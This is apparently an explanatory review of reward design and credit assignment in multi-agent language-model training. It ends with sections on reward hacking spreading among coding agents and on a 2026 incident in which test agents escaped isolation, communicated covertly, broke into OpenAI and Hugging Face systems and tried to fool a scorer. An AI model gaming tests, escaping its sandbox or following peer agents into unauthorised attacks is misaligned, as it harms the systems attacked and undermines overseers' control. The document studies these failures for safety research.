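To turn this number into a training signal, eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and the program calculates for each team

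advantage = (team's reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Training makes a team's tokens more likely if the team's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight teams succeed, each using half its allowance, and the other six fail. The successful teams earn 0.875 each, so all their tokens get an advantage of about +1.73, while the failed teams' tokens get −0.58. An agent that wrote nothing useful in a successful team gets the same advantage as the one that found the answer. Only comparisons over many problems can separate useful habits from useless ones.

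The token penalty can strongly affect training even though its weight is only 0.25. If all eight teams succeed, four with 40% of their token allowance and four with 60%, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.85 but the advantages are +1 and −1. On problems that every team solves, training therefore favors only using fewer tokens.

### Collecting every piece or finding one exit

In the first of the study's two tasks, each agent gets a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full list in order. This resembles coverage because the team needs every number, and a second copy of the same number adds nothing. But a coverage reward would increase with each number collected, while here a list with three of the four numbers earns nothing.

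In the second task, the agents search a branching maze for an exit. They all start in the same room, each junction has three doors, and the exit is in one of 27 dead ends. The episode ends when the first agent reaches the exit. A full search can take 780 moves, which is usually too many for a single agent. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, so agents that choose doors in similar ways tend to explore the same branch.

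As teams grow, the first task gets harder and the second gets easier. Suppose each message has a 95% chance of getting through and being recorded correctly. An agent that needs three numbers from its teammates then gets them all 86% of the time, but one that needs fifteen gets them all 46% of the time. In the maze, if each agent independently has a 30% chance of finding the exit, at least one agent in a team of four finds it 76% of the time, and a team of sixteen almost always finds it.

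In the number task, teams trained with the team reward succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate was 35% when the model was trained to imitate its own successful teams, and 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Under the individual reward, agents learned to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending their own at all. Sending a number helps only an agent's teammates, so each agent does best by waiting, but if they all wait, none can complete the list. Under the team reward, every agent ended up broadcasting its number exactly once in about 80% of teams.

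In the maze, the individual reward worked about as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. That explains why agents read reports, but not why they send them. A better explanation may be that the maze agents started with demonstrations that included messages, and training on the individual reward did not remove the habit of sending them. The number agents had no demonstrations.

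In the maze, success under the team reward fell by 19 percentage points when agents could not communicate. Communication also cut the overlap between the rooms that agents explored nearly in half. Silent teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third door than when it was behind the first, while communicating teams did about equally well in both cases because their agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished.

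A harder comparison is with agents that train alone on the same budget and then search independently. Four communicating agents weren't clearly better than four independent ones after correction for multiple comparisons. Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven percentage points. In larger groups, independent agents nearly always succeed anyway, so communication mainly allows a smaller team to do the same job. The study used two small models and one training run per condition, so repeating the training could change some of these results.

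### Credit when agents take turns

Many language-model teams work in a fixed order: one agent plans, the next writes code and a third checks it. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, define an agent's credit in such a team as

expected team reward after its action − expected team reward just before it.

Suppose a planner chooses between two approaches. The coder succeeds 80% of the time with the first and 40% with the second, and the planner picks each half the time, so the team starts with a 60% chance of success. Choosing the first approach raises that to 80%, so the planner gets +0.2. If the coder's program then fails, the coder gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and the planner keeps its +0.2. A plain team reward would penalise both for the coder's mistake.

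COSAC estimates these credits without extra tests of the team's work. It fits a separate score to each agent's actions so that the scores add up as closely as possible to the team reward. It estimates how an early action affects later agents by sampling what they would do next and evaluating the result with the fitted scores. An agent's credit has a direct part for its own action and an indirect part for the actions it leads others to take.

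In a simple test problem with 16 agents, the mean squared error of COSAC's credits was a thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the same credit. Deshmukh and colleagues also measured regret, the gap between the reward a team earns during training and the most it could earn. On science questions, regret was 17% lower with COSAC than with the best alternative that doesn't train a critic. On Python programming it was 61% lower, but that comparison was only with the shared-credit method.

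Adding up separate scores causes the same problem here as in VDN. Suppose a team succeeds only if two agents choose different methods. Each method succeeds half the time when averaged over the partner's choices, so the separate scores give neither agent any credit. Deshmukh and colleagues handle a case of this kind by adding scores for pairs of actions, which requires knowing that pairs matter.

### The partner that stops reasoning

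*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found idle agents in a system from *ReMA* (2025), in which one agent plans and monitors progress while another does the detailed reasoning. The two take turns and share one network, and only the final answer earns reward. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank output or repeated the planner's text, and the planner did almost all the work.

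To measure this, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A message that makes no difference to what follows suggests a lazy author. They compared several versions on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Version | Score | Reasoning agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | Substantial |
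| After ReMA training | 74.4 | Much lower than the planner's |
| ReMA training, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 | Higher, but lower than before training |
| The paper's own method | 78.4 | Less laziness |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed an idle partner. The change in influence is much better evidence.

Part of the cause is that the learning algorithm divides the training signal from each attempt by its number of turns. Each turn counts for a half when a correct answer takes two turns but only a sixth when it takes six, so an early choice that shortens the conversation from six turns to two is reinforced about three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were consistently shorter.

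The paper also argues that short failures receive a smaller penalty than long ones, but its formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger. The bias therefore favours short conversations only when an attempt does better than average. This may partly explain why removing the division reduced the laziness without ending it.

The paper's method also rewards steps that influence what comes next and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Rewarding influence has the weakness already described for LAIES.

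### Delegating too little or too much

An orchestrator is an agent that can divide a job among helpers. It may do everything itself or launch helpers that add nothing.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes an agent that was optimising a program and could launch a partner, but never did. In the next version, a supervisor divided the work. One agent established that a difficult problem was a dead end while another made improvements elsewhere, and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.49. Adding the supervisor changed the team's organisation, not its reward, so the case shows only that an agent may not seek help when it can.

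A designer could respond by rewarding parallel work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains an orchestrator on the sum of four rewards: 1 for a correct answer, up to 1 for correct formatting, up to 1 for variety, and a reward for efficiency. Half of the variety reward depends on whether the orchestrator makes enough calls at once. Because the rewards are added, the orchestrator can earn this 0.5 even if its answer is wrong. When every attempt at a hard question fails, only such bonuses distinguish one attempt from another. This risk follows from the formula, not from observed behaviour, and the efficiency reward may offset it.

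Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator with a penalty for empty parallel work. Creating a helper is one of the actions the orchestrator learns to choose, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Moonshot reports up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps. The training uses a measure called critical steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding. The penalty shows that Moonshot took the problem seriously, but not how often the orchestrator padded its work or whether the penalty stopped it.

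Using more helpers doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed with a moderate number. The benchmark calculates this gain by dividing the time the work would take in sequence by the time it actually took. Three helpers that all do the same ten-minute job would therefore score a gain of 3, although two of them are redundant, so rewarding the gain directly would create another loophole.

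### Cheating can spread without training

Language models can also pick up bad behaviour from teammates without any change to their networks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

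When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Team-reward training didn't cause this, because every agent used a released model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were fixed. Only what the agents read could change their behaviour. Earlier training may have made some models easier to influence than others, but the experiments didn't train them to cheat or copy.

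The jump from 7% to 94% also overstates the effect of the cheat itself. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A closer comparison varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
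| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example had a large effect on all three. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this. The example may also help by showing agents how to pass the test, which would explain why copying stayed as high as 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing cheats that were nearly all marked as rejected. Rejecting a cheat therefore isn't enough to prevent cheating if other agents can still read it.

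Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

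A much larger case of agents influencing one another occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

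Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They caught several errors in that analysis and expect others remain.

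Most of this was an attempt to get a passing score without doing the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and these made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they found it. They looked for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn more about it. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so this did not improve their scores.

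The agents also divided up the work. Some investigated, others coordinated, and one sent hundreds of assignments. Surprisingly, some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Many of these agents thought their own score was already lost, so the sacrifice was small. But the investigators also describe an agent with a large remaining budget that hesitated to end its run early and did so after others pressed it.

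### Why did agents risk their own scores?

OpenAI trains some models to delegate tasks and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* documents rare cases in which agents communicated through improvised channels during training, even when this tool was unavailable, and says that training then reinforced the behaviour. Over part of one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept to themselves, became much more common.

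OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training with the collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. The company has seen the training data, so its view deserves weight, but it is still an inference because the published accounts don't compare models trained with and without the tool. It is also a better explanation of why agents sought each other out than of why they gave up their own scores.

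One conjecture is that OpenAI trained agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task, so their expected total score is 1. If one abandons its task to gather information that raises the other four to 50%, the expected total rises to 2. The helping agent would lose 0.2 under an individual reward but gain 1 under a shared one, so training on the shared reward would favour helping. The agents might then keep doing this in a test where they no longer share their scores.

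This would explain the behaviour, but nothing published shows that OpenAI used such a reward for these models. The team spirit setting in its Dota 2 agents is weak evidence about language models trained years later. The conjecture also requires each agent to have had its own score to lose during training, and a helper that only works for an orchestrator doesn't have one. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that public information shows only the training of such helpers.

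A rival explanation is that this kind of training was enough on its own. A helper rewarded for the orchestrator's success can do well by carrying out whatever requests it finds, without working out who benefits. It might then treat a stranger's post on a message board as an assignment. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes helper training made agents defer to one another, which goes further than OpenAI's own explanation of the improvised communication. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken posts as instructions, and that one researcher mentioned collaboration training as a possible reason. Their investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

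These two explanations predict different behavior. Agents that had learned to value the group's total score should make sacrifices when the expected benefit is large, whether or not anyone asks, while agents that had learned to follow instructions should make them mainly when another agent tells them to.

The transcripts contain both patterns. After one agent suggested a risky way to learn about the scorer, several others near the end of their runs quickly tried it, and some described this as altruistic. The agent that suggested it later dropped its own attempt, judging that the extra information wasn't worth the risk to its task. In other cases, recruiters pressed reluctant agents to keep their promises. OpenAI also describes an agent that paused over an unauthorised action and went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

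A third possibility, raised in the post *Liquid intelligence*, is that training gives agents little reason to distinguish their own text from another model's, so they adopt a peer's plan as their own. The post's author calls this unproven.

| Explanation | What the evidence documents | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration training generalised | OpenAI trained models to collaborate, and some also used unofficial channels in training | That the training caused the unofficial contact |
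| Shared reward taught sacrifice | Some agents risked their own scores to help others | That their training reward included other agents' scores |
| Agents learned to follow messages | Agents accepted assignments and gave in to pressure | That training had rewarded them for doing so |
| Agents don't separate their own text from others' | Agents took up one another's projects | That they failed to make this distinction |

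Much of the incident may be explainable without sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited access to the scorer or information about it, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. The categories overlapped, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail. Vaid's experiments show that peer influence doesn't require shared rewards.

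A lab could test the shared-reward conjecture directly by training some copies of a model on a shared score and others on individual scores, then giving each copy the chance to sacrifice its own score to help its peers. The lab should ask half the copies to make the sacrifice and tell the other half only that it would help.
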